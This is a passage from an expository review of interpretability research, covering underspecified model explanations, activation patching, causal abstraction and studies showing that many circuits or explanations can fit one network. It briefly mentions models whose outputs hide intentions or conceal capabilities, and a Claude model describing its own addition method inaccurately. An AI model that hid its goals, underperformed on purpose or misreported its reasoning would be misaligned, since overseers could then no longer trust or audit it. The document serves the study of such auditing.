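The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters, far fewer than the largest current models, so the spread between copies may be different today. Repeating these experiments on a frontier model would mean training it dozens of times. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently and named the cost of training several large models as an obstacle.

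Current language models show a milder version of the effect. In Mayne and colleagues' employee example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer to the first question but used different rules. Because the models came from different companies and were trained on different data, the example can't show how much models from one company's pipeline would differ by chance.

This problem may shrink with more training data. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) fitted several kinds of model to five public datasets on subjects such as heart disease and credit. They used a standard method to score how much each feature contributed to each model's predictions. The scores varied widely with fewer than 128 training examples but gradually converged as the training data grew. If this held generally, good models trained on large datasets would tend towards the same reasons.

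The models in Li (2026), *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, also disagreed less than Li suggests. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four inputs and trained five kinds of model, all of which predicted the scores well. The models differed in how much importance they gave each input, which Li emphasises, but all five ranked recent credit inquiries first and length of credit history second, as the true formula does. Only the order of the other two inputs varied, and their true importance was almost equal (25 and 24).

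Li drew the four inputs independently, so none could stand in for another. In real data, inputs are often correlated. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The models did about equally well on British patients, but their performance varied far more on patients from other backgrounds. More data helps if it includes cases where the rival rules give different answers. McCoy's 100 copies all learned from the same large dataset, which evidently contained too few sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails.

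D'Amour (2021) argues in *Revisiting Rashomon* that, over the previous decade, models had gained more room to differ as they became more accurate. Researchers had improved accuracy by searching ever larger classes of models, and those classes contained many more ways to do well on a test. He contrasts this with the hope that more accurate models will have less room to differ, since a model that imitates nature closely enough might have to work the way nature does.

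### Picking the right model from a list

Comparing models with one another doesn't show how often an observer would choose the wrong one, because that requires knowing which model produced the behaviour. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) met this requirement by generating the behaviour from known models.

Avitan and Golan started from a common way to study human vision, in which people pick the odd one out of three photographs and researchers test which neural network best predicts those choices. A network's internal representation of the photographs rarely matches human judgments without adjustment, so researchers first fit a linear transformation that reweights and mixes the network's features to predict human choices as well as possible. Avitan and Golan did this with 20 networks and millions of human choices. Several networks predicted the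 choices almost as well as the randomness in people's answers allows, and no network was significantly better than all the others.

They then had one of the fitted networks make the choices instead of people, with about as much randomness as in the human choices. They refitted all 20 networks from scratch to predict these new choices, including the network that had made them. If the method works, that network should predict them best.

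| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the right network won |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so behaviour did carry a lot of information about which network had produced it. But the success rate levelled off, and a version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly came out as the best match for choices that other networks had made. When Avitan and Golan added ten more candidates, the success rate levelled off near 70%. Even the easier task of identifying the kind of training a network had received succeeded only 73.7% of the time.

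Refitting caused much of the trouble because it let wrong networks fit the data more closely. When Avitan and Golan allowed less refitting, they could identify the right network more easily, but the networks predicted human choices less well. Explanations in words can be similarly flexible. "The model weighs the applicant's overall profile" fits almost any decision, because a reader can adjust what it means after seeing the answer. A pass is stronger evidence if the explanation yields a definite prediction beforehand.

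Avitan and Golan chose the photographs in their experiment at random, but they recommend picking cases on which the candidates disagree, which a tester running a counterfactual check can do. That should make the right explanation easier to find than it was in their experiment. However, their list of candidates always included the right network. An auditor's list of explanations for a language model may not include the true one, in which case even the best-fitting candidate is wrong.

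### Many models or many explanations

All this evidence concerns sets of models, but a counterfactual check usually examines one model. An auditor testing a chatbot has a single trained network with fixed weights and wants to know why it behaves as it does. D'Amour and colleagues similarly write that stress-test results are about individual trained models, not architectures or learning algorithms. Ganesh and colleagues define multiplicity as a difference between two models, and by "explanation multiplicity" they mean that equally good models have conflicting explanations, not that one model has several.

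The formula for the Rashomon set can still describe the auditor's problem if F is a class of candidate explanations instead of trained models, and L(f) is the share of checks on which explanation f mispredicts this particular network's behavior. If at least one candidate gets every check right and the tolerance ε is zero, the Rashomon set equals the surviving set. A small positive tolerance allows for randomness in the network's answers.

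Fisher and colleagues did something like this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The company kept the model secret, but its scores for people in Broward County, Florida, were public. The researchers looked for models that predicted those scores well and measured how much such models could rely on race, sex and features that might stand in for them. If at least one of these models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did, which the researchers had to assume, then COMPAS's own reliance lay within the range they found. They concluded that race and sex were probably not the main factors in its scores. An auditor can therefore sometimes answer a question about a model without identifying the one true explanation, because the answer is the same under all the good candidates. Fisher and colleagues noted, however, that computing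 this range for neural networks was still an open problem.

An observer testing a single model faces the same uncertainty. Suppose an auditor can send sentences to one of McCoy's 100 copies without knowing which. The copy that scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects and the one that scored 66% behave much alike on ordinary sentences. To tell them apart, the auditor must think of sentences on which they differ, without knowing what the copies have learned.

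We can't count the explanations that fit a chatbot by counting the models its developer might have trained instead. Many models can share one explanation. The ten units in a layer of a network can be put in 3,628,800 orders, and if their connections move with them, every order gives a different list of weights that computes exactly the same function. One model can also have many candidate explanations. If a training procedure returned an identical network every time, an auditor who had run only two checks on it would still be left with every explanation that fits those two results. Whether the chatbot's internals also fit several explanations is a separate question.

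Breiman's remedy of averaging the predictions of many good models doesn't solve this problem either, though it often improves accuracy. D'Amour objects that averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer. The objection is stronger for an auditor, because if one explanation of a decision is that savings mattered and another is that they didn't, a mixture of the two describes neither.

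A fixed network's rule doesn't change, so an auditor's results accumulate and each new check can rule out more explanations. This advantage lasts until the developer retrains the network. Ganesh and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations generated for one good model often fail on another, so a pass for one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next.

Studies of retrained copies can also help with the cases an auditor hasn't tested. A defender of counterfactual checks has to predict the model's behaviour in those cases, usually by assuming that training favours some rules over others. For McCoy's passive sentences, that assumption would have worked well, because all 100 copies behaved almost identically and an auditor could have tested a few to learn what to expect from the rest. It would have been much less reliable for sentences with swapped subjects and objects. An auditor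 who knew the architecture, the training data and the standard test score still couldn't have predicted whether a given copy would get none right or two thirds.

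## The case for looking inside the model

A real model can add numbers by one method and describe another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a simple case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1.

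Tracing the model's computation of 36 + 59 revealed two parallel paths. One estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, and neither path carries a 1.

Both accounts predict 95 and the right answer to any other sum, so no check on correct sums can distinguish them. Mistakes might help, since a forgotten carry makes a sum ten too low, while a poor estimate could make it ten too low or ten too high. But a model that rarely gets such sums wrong gives a tester few mistakes to examine.

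Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add by whatever method training produced.

Few people need to know how Haiku adds, but the same gap can matter a lot elsewhere. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that internal evidence is most needed for finding intentions that a model's outputs hide, showing that a model lacks a capability, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but a model that fails to display one may still have it.

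### How the researchers traced the sum

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. Its 30 million units, called features, often stand for something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another on the way to the answer.

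Because the graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. To test it, the researchers changed the corresponding features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph implied. They had labelled the features before seeing the results. Even so, the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

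One test used a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year, 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active too, because the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

This is good evidence that the model uses the lookup, but it does little to rule out carrying, because nine plus nine also carries a 1 and the school method would give 1998 too. Swapping in the feature for adding 1 and 2 on 36 + 59 would be more telling, because 1 + 2 carries nothing. The school method would then give 83, while an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 would give 93. The case against the model's own account rests mainly on the estimating path, which is not part of the school method.

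### Removing a part or replacing it

Researchers who want to know what a component does usually start with ablation. They run the model on an input, then run it again with the component's activation set to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output changes, the component mattered on that input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares this to studies in which neuroscientists damage a brain region and watch for a deficit. It points out that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

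Activation patching gets closer to the how. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on one input, the source, and save the component's activation.
2. Run the model on a second input, the base, but overwrite that component with the saved activation.
3. Let the rest of the computation proceed as normal and compare the output with the ordinary output for the base.

Barez and colleagues write the effect as

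effect = M(ordinary run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output, such as how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. Some researchers also count ablation as patching, with zero or an average as the saved value. A related method, path patching, changes only what one component sends to another, so it can show which connection carried the information.

Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku's internal features to find out how it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers Austin. It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Both explanations predict the same answer. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered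 Sacramento, although the prompt still contained Dallas.

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't account for that answer. The swap doesn't rule out such a link, and Lindsey and colleagues found one operating alongside the two-step route. But the swap does show that the answer depends partly on the state, which no edit to the prompt could have shown so directly. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt would have produced Sacramento whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised a capital for each city.

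The researchers also looked inside Haiku as it wrote poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A reader can't tell from the finished poem whether the model chose the rhyme in advance or improvised until it needed one. The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, they activated features for a word they chose at the same point, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the method may miss some of its plans.

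### Testing a whole algorithm

The Dallas swap tests one step. To test a complete account of how a network solves a task, researchers use a theory called causal abstraction. They write an algorithm with a few variables that a person can understand and propose an alignment, which matches each variable to activations in the network. The algorithm describes the network exactly under that alignment if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

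Geiger and colleagues describe a puzzle about four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. A network that had memorised the answer for every input would behave identically.

Suppose the base input is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the first pair is a square and a triangle, which don't match. In an interchange intervention, the researcher takes the activations that supposedly record whether the first pair matches, copies them from the source run into the base run, and leaves everything else alone. According to the algorithm, the network should now treat both pairs as mismatched and answer "true". If those activations recorded something else, we would have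 no reason to expect that answer.

An algorithm's interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions whose effect it predicts correctly. If the source is always the same as the base, copying the activations changes nothing, and IIA is just ordinary accuracy. Using different sources makes the test stronger. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs on which to observe behaviour, but 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the algorithm's two intermediate results.

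A low score can mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the alignment is. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difference with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The model answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, and it is right on all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm stores the first input, stores the second, and checks that both are 1.

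Suppose the first unit stores the first input and the second unit stores the second. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), and we copy the first unit's value from the source to the base, the algorithm has two 1s and predicts "true". In the network, the first unit's copied value is 0.60 and the second unit keeps its base value of 0.94. These add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Across both units and all sixteen combinations of base and source, the algorithm predicts 30 of 32 results correctly, an IIA of 94%.

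The network stores the two inputs separately, but each unit holds a mixture of both because the units' values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, intervenes, and then restores the rotation, every prediction comes true, so IIA is 100%. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed a method that automatically searches for the best rotation. On a network trained to solve the puzzle about pairs, they found a rotation with an IIA of 100%.

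They also got an IIA of 100% for a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split the corresponding activations into a part for each word. The model had stored the two words side by side and had not yet worked out the relation between them at that point. In the network for the puzzle about pairs, the activations that recorded whether a pair matched couldn't be split into a part for each shape. Both networks had a perfect IIA, so it took further internal tests to find this difference.

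### Queries, candidates and error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides a common framework for describing all these tests. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses because they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper often criticizes research on model internals, but its framework gives the clearest account of what such research can add.

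The framework describes a test by three choices. The first is a set of queries, which are questions about what the model does under various conditions, together with how often each comes up. Next comes a class of admissible explanations, each of which has to give an answer to every query. The last is a measure of error, D, which compares an explanation's answer with what the model actually does. An explanation e then has an average error of

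L(e) = average over queries q of D(what the model does on q, what e predicts for q)

| Test | Queries | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual check | Edits to the input or written reasoning | Accounts that predict the model's answer | Share of wrong predictions |
| Ordinary circuit test | The output when everything outside the circuit is ablated | Sets of components | Distance between the two outputs |
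| IIA | Interchange interventions | Alignments between an algorithm and the network | Share of wrong predictions |

In this notation, IIA is exactly 1 − L(e). A question is identifiable if a single explanation in the class has the lowest average error L(e), perhaps after counting trivial variations as the same explanation. If several tie, an honest report lists all of them. Even unlimited data on the same queries would not break the tie.

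The paper separates two sources of ties between explanations. In tests of behaviour, the main source is underspecification, where the evidence is too thin to choose between very different explanations. The main remedy is to narrow the class of explanations. In tests that change a network's internals, the main source is overdetermination, where several mechanisms in the network could each produce the behaviour alone. The main remedy in this case is to ask more varied questions.

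### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates overdetermination with a network small enough to analyse completely. The input, X, is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X. The output, Y, is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. A tester who can only observe behaviour can learn that Y copies X by trying both inputs, but can learn nothing more.

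There are four candidate circuits: neither unit, {A}, {B}, and {A, B}. The ordinary test sets every unit outside the circuit to 0 and compares the output with that of the full network. If X is 1 with probability p, the candidates do as follows:

- The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1, and its error is p.
- With {A}, B is 0 and the output equals A. Since A equals X, the error is 0.
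- With {B}, the same reasoning applies with the units exchanged, and the error is again 0.
- With {A, B}, there is nothing to remove, and the error is 0.

Three candidate circuits fit perfectly: {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, but here that preference rules out only {A, B} and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other preference that treats the two units alike can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

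The next step is to force one unit to 1 regardless of the input. A candidate circuit that includes the unit uses this new value when computing its output. If the circuit leaves the unit out, it holds the unit at 0 and so predicts no effect.

| | Output, nothing forced | Output, A forced to 1 | Output, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | X | 1 | 1 |
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
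| {A} | X | 1 | X |
| {B} | X | X | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 |

When the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1 for either input. {B} predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong whenever X is 0, so its error on this query is 1 − p. Forcing B to 1 eliminates {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} predicts every output correctly, and the preference for small circuits had ruled it out.

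Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 is an interchange intervention, because A is 1 when X is 1. This is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rates interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above the ordinary circuit test.

The difference would matter to a developer who wanted to stop the behaviour. If they accepted {A} and disabled A, the network would carry on exactly as before, using B. If they ablated the units one at a time, they would see no change either time and might conclude that neither mattered. Large models have this kind of redundancy too. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

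### What more questions can do

The example follows a general rule, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls monotonicity. Write Z(μ) for the set of explanations that answer every query in a collection μ exactly. If a larger collection μ′ contains all the queries in μ, then

Z(μ′) ⊆ Z(μ)

Adding queries can only shrink the set of exact fits or leave it unchanged, because an explanation that gets every query in the larger collection right must also get every query in the smaller one right. The paper states this rule for cases in which at least one admissible explanation is exactly right.

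The strongest argument for looking inside the model is that someone with intervention access can run every test available with black-box access, and others as well. So for any fixed list of candidate explanations, adding internal evidence to behavioural evidence can't increase the number that fit exactly. In the two-pathway network, it reduces that number from three to one.

The rule applies only when the fit is exact and the list of candidate explanations stays fixed. But researchers usually accept explanations that are right most of the time. An explanation that gets 2 queries out of 10 wrong has an error of 20%, but if a researcher adds 90 easy queries that it gets right, its error falls to 2%. Looking inside the model also usually makes the list longer, because an explanation can now specify which units produce the answer as well as what the answer will be, and with a longer list, more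 explanations may fit. Even if one explanation has a high IIA, an incompatible one can score just as high.

The two-pathway example also depended on someone knowing what to change. The network had only two internal units, and forcing each to 1 was enough to separate the candidates. In a large model, a backup pathway may operate on only some inputs, so a researcher can't know in advance which components to change, or on which prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the right set of interventions for such a model as an open problem.

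## The case that internal evidence is ambiguous too

Researchers can list every possible explanation of a very small network's internals and count how many pass a test, which nobody can do for a large model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with only a few units, searched through their possible explanations and usually found a great many that passed perfectly. Later studies found ambiguity in language models too, although some of it disappears once we ask what makes two explanations incompatible.

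### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

One of the networks has two hidden layers of three units and computes exclusive or (XOR). It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1, checks whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same output, but when both inputs are 1, both of the first algorithm's checks succeed and both of the second's fail.

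Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. The first was to locate circuits and then interpret them. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret every unit in each of these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

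The same network can have many interpretations, partly because an activation is a number and the researcher has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, the unit computes OR, and with a cut-off between 1 and 2, it computes AND. Some cut-offs fail because they discard information that later units need, but many remain valid.

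The second way starts with the algorithm. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The test therefore couldn't show which algorithm the network used or which units carried it out.

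When they repeated both searches on networks of different sizes, the median number of explanations rose steeply.

| Search | Layers of 2 units | Layers of 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with the location | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting with the algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the second. The figures for the first search are underestimates, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

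Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the counts, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network with more tasks has fewer spare units. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks but also have far more units, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think that anyone who expects this should show why.

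Simplicity couldn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether we need a single explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If all the surviving explanations of a model let us predict its behaviour and control it, perhaps any of them will do.

That reply works only if the surviving explanations have the same implications for whatever the overseer plans to do. In the network with two redundant pathways, they implied disabling different units.

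### When any alignment is allowed

To match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, Geiger and colleagues looked for the best rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the researcher can use any reversible transformation, however complicated. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, given five assumptions:

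- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for strings of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because every input produces its own pattern of activations. A complicated enough transformation can map that pattern to the value the algorithm's variable should have and store the value separately. The researcher then replaces the stored value with one from another input. The inverse transformation converts the result into activations that make the network output whatever the algorithm predicts. The transformation therefore performs the computation that the researcher meant to attribute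 to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such an alignment can be found in practice, which a proof that it exists doesn't guarantee, using the puzzle about whether two pairs of items match. With rotations and similar linear transformations, IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggested that the variables were no longer there in a simple form. With a flexible non-linear transformation, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

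They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models. In one example, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Flexible alignments reached an IIA of almost 100% on models with random weights, although these models couldn't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. With an alignment this flexible, a high IIA doesn't even show that a model has learned the task, let alone how the model does it.

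One reply is to allow only linear transformations, and there is some evidence for this. As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the task, the IIA of linear alignments rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible alignment scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear alignments. Linear alignments sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. And they may miss information that a model stores in some other form, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

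Requiring the mapping to be linear doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues tested mappings that were stricter than rotations, because they matched each variable to whole units, and 159 of these mappings still had perfect IIA.

Testing an alignment on new cases can expose one that has only memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the alignment and another to test it, IIA was low. But the alignments worked on new sentences that reused the same names, so whether a test exposes memorisation depends on how its cases differ from the training examples.

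### Seven defensible choices

A company that has to explain its model to a regulator also needs other analysts to reach the same explanation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether circuits could provide reliable evidence for that documentation. The study used GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and the same task of completing a sentence with the right name.

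An analyst looking for a circuit has to make many choices. Mahale varied seven: the objective that guides the search, the kind of ablation, the altered prompts used for comparison, the measure of a circuit's quality, the threshold that sets its size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

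A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine statements about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved. The most common, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it depended on a few components, mainly in the late layers.

Mahale measured disagreement with the flip rate, the probability that two different analyses lead to different statements. If N is the total number of analyses and n_c is the number that led to statement c, the flip rate is

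F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The result was 73.2%. Mahale also proposed a rule for when evidence is good enough to file with a regulator, called the filability criterion. For a tolerance α, it requires that

(largest n_c) / N ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses have to give the same statement. Only 41.1% did, so the evidence failed by a wide margin.

With this criterion, a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is best. But it only measures agreement, and every analyst could agree on a false statement. Vaguer statements also satisfy it more easily. The vaguest one Mahale tried had only two possible versions, and the more common one reached 72.9%, which still failed. But a statement like "the model uses some of its layers" would always pass.

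Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The measure of a circuit's quality | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size | 27.5% |
| The circuit's size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| The circuit's size, using randomly chosen circuits | 42.3% |

Among circuits of the same size, the real ones agreed more often than the random ones, so they contain some information about the model. Random circuits had a lower flip rate than real ones when all sizes were combined, at 67.7%, but this is because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches nearly every component in the model, so all random circuits that large produce the same statement. Analysts who agree on the size of a real circuit still disagree about which layers matter in more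 than a quarter of cases.

All this comes from one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on a Pythia model and says the effect of scale is unknown.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits may look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. A model reads a sequence such as A B C D, sees A B C again later, and has to answer D. The researchers used words of differing frequency as the items and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different connections, which made it look as if the models handled rare and common words differently.

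The differences did not matter, since connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained some small models to follow two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt, and their tests correctly detected the difference. They conclude that search methods pick from among interchangeable circuits.

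Researchers found that a common way of testing circuits overstated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This happened because the test keeps every outgoing connection from a chosen component, including connections that the search rejected.

If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable too, the flip rate would exaggerate the problem, so Mahale checked whether they succeeded and failed on the same examples. Two circuits gave matching results on 60% of examples, but almost all of this agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

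That is a good reason to reject full interchangeability, but the circuits also varied greatly in accuracy. At the low end it was about 51%, and circuits that barely do the task aren't serious explanations of how the model does it. Where accuracy was about 95%, pairs of circuits agreed on about 92% of examples. Kappa was low there too, but the circuits disagreed only on the few examples that one of them got wrong.

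The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a single search method and changed the words, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Circuits found by one method for different words could easily be interchangeable even if circuits found by different methods are not.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons didn't change the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined what this kind of result can show, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

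In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This result doesn't establish that the selected neurons store facts about capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions. If the neurons had carried the fact that Paris is the capital of France, values from a question about Sweden should have disrupted the answer. They changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. Setting the activations to zero did damage, so the model depended on this steady signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about a particular country. The random-neuron control showed only that the selected neurons mattered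 more than typical ones.

The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons when the model was asked only for the main character, then copied them into its run on the full question. This made the model favour the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

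Flipping the answer rarely required the full group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer on 3 of the 10 questions that the full group flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

The neurons' effects were nearly additive, which suggests a less puzzling account than the XOR network's, although here too several explanations seem to work. Suppose twelve committee members support a motion that needs five votes. Two separate groups of five could each carry it, but they aren't rival explanations of why it passed. Similarly, "these four neurons are enough to flip the answer" and "those four are enough" can both be true. They conflict only if each is taken to describe the whole mechanism.

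The effect of the model's confidence fits this account. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model only modestly preferred the right answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it preferred that answer more strongly. A stronger preference takes more neurons to overturn, so two successful subsets are more likely to overlap. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data, so this pattern is only suggestive. Yavuz also tested few questions and intervened only at the last token of the prompt. Other alternatives may exist among the neurons Yavuz didn't select.

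### When two explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An account of what a program does is compatible with an account of its code, because the two simplify the program differently. But whether two algorithms are different depends on how much detail we include when describing them.

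The best-known example involves modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually placed the numbers around circles, but they seemed to use two different algorithms.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

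The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the point. If the two numbers are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre, which belongs to no slice.

Both algorithms score every possible answer c and choose the highest. For inputs a and b, with an angle of w between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

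clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor in the pizza score doesn't depend on c. It therefore leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged unless it is zero, but it makes the scores weaker for numbers that are far apart. With w = 30°, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
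| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

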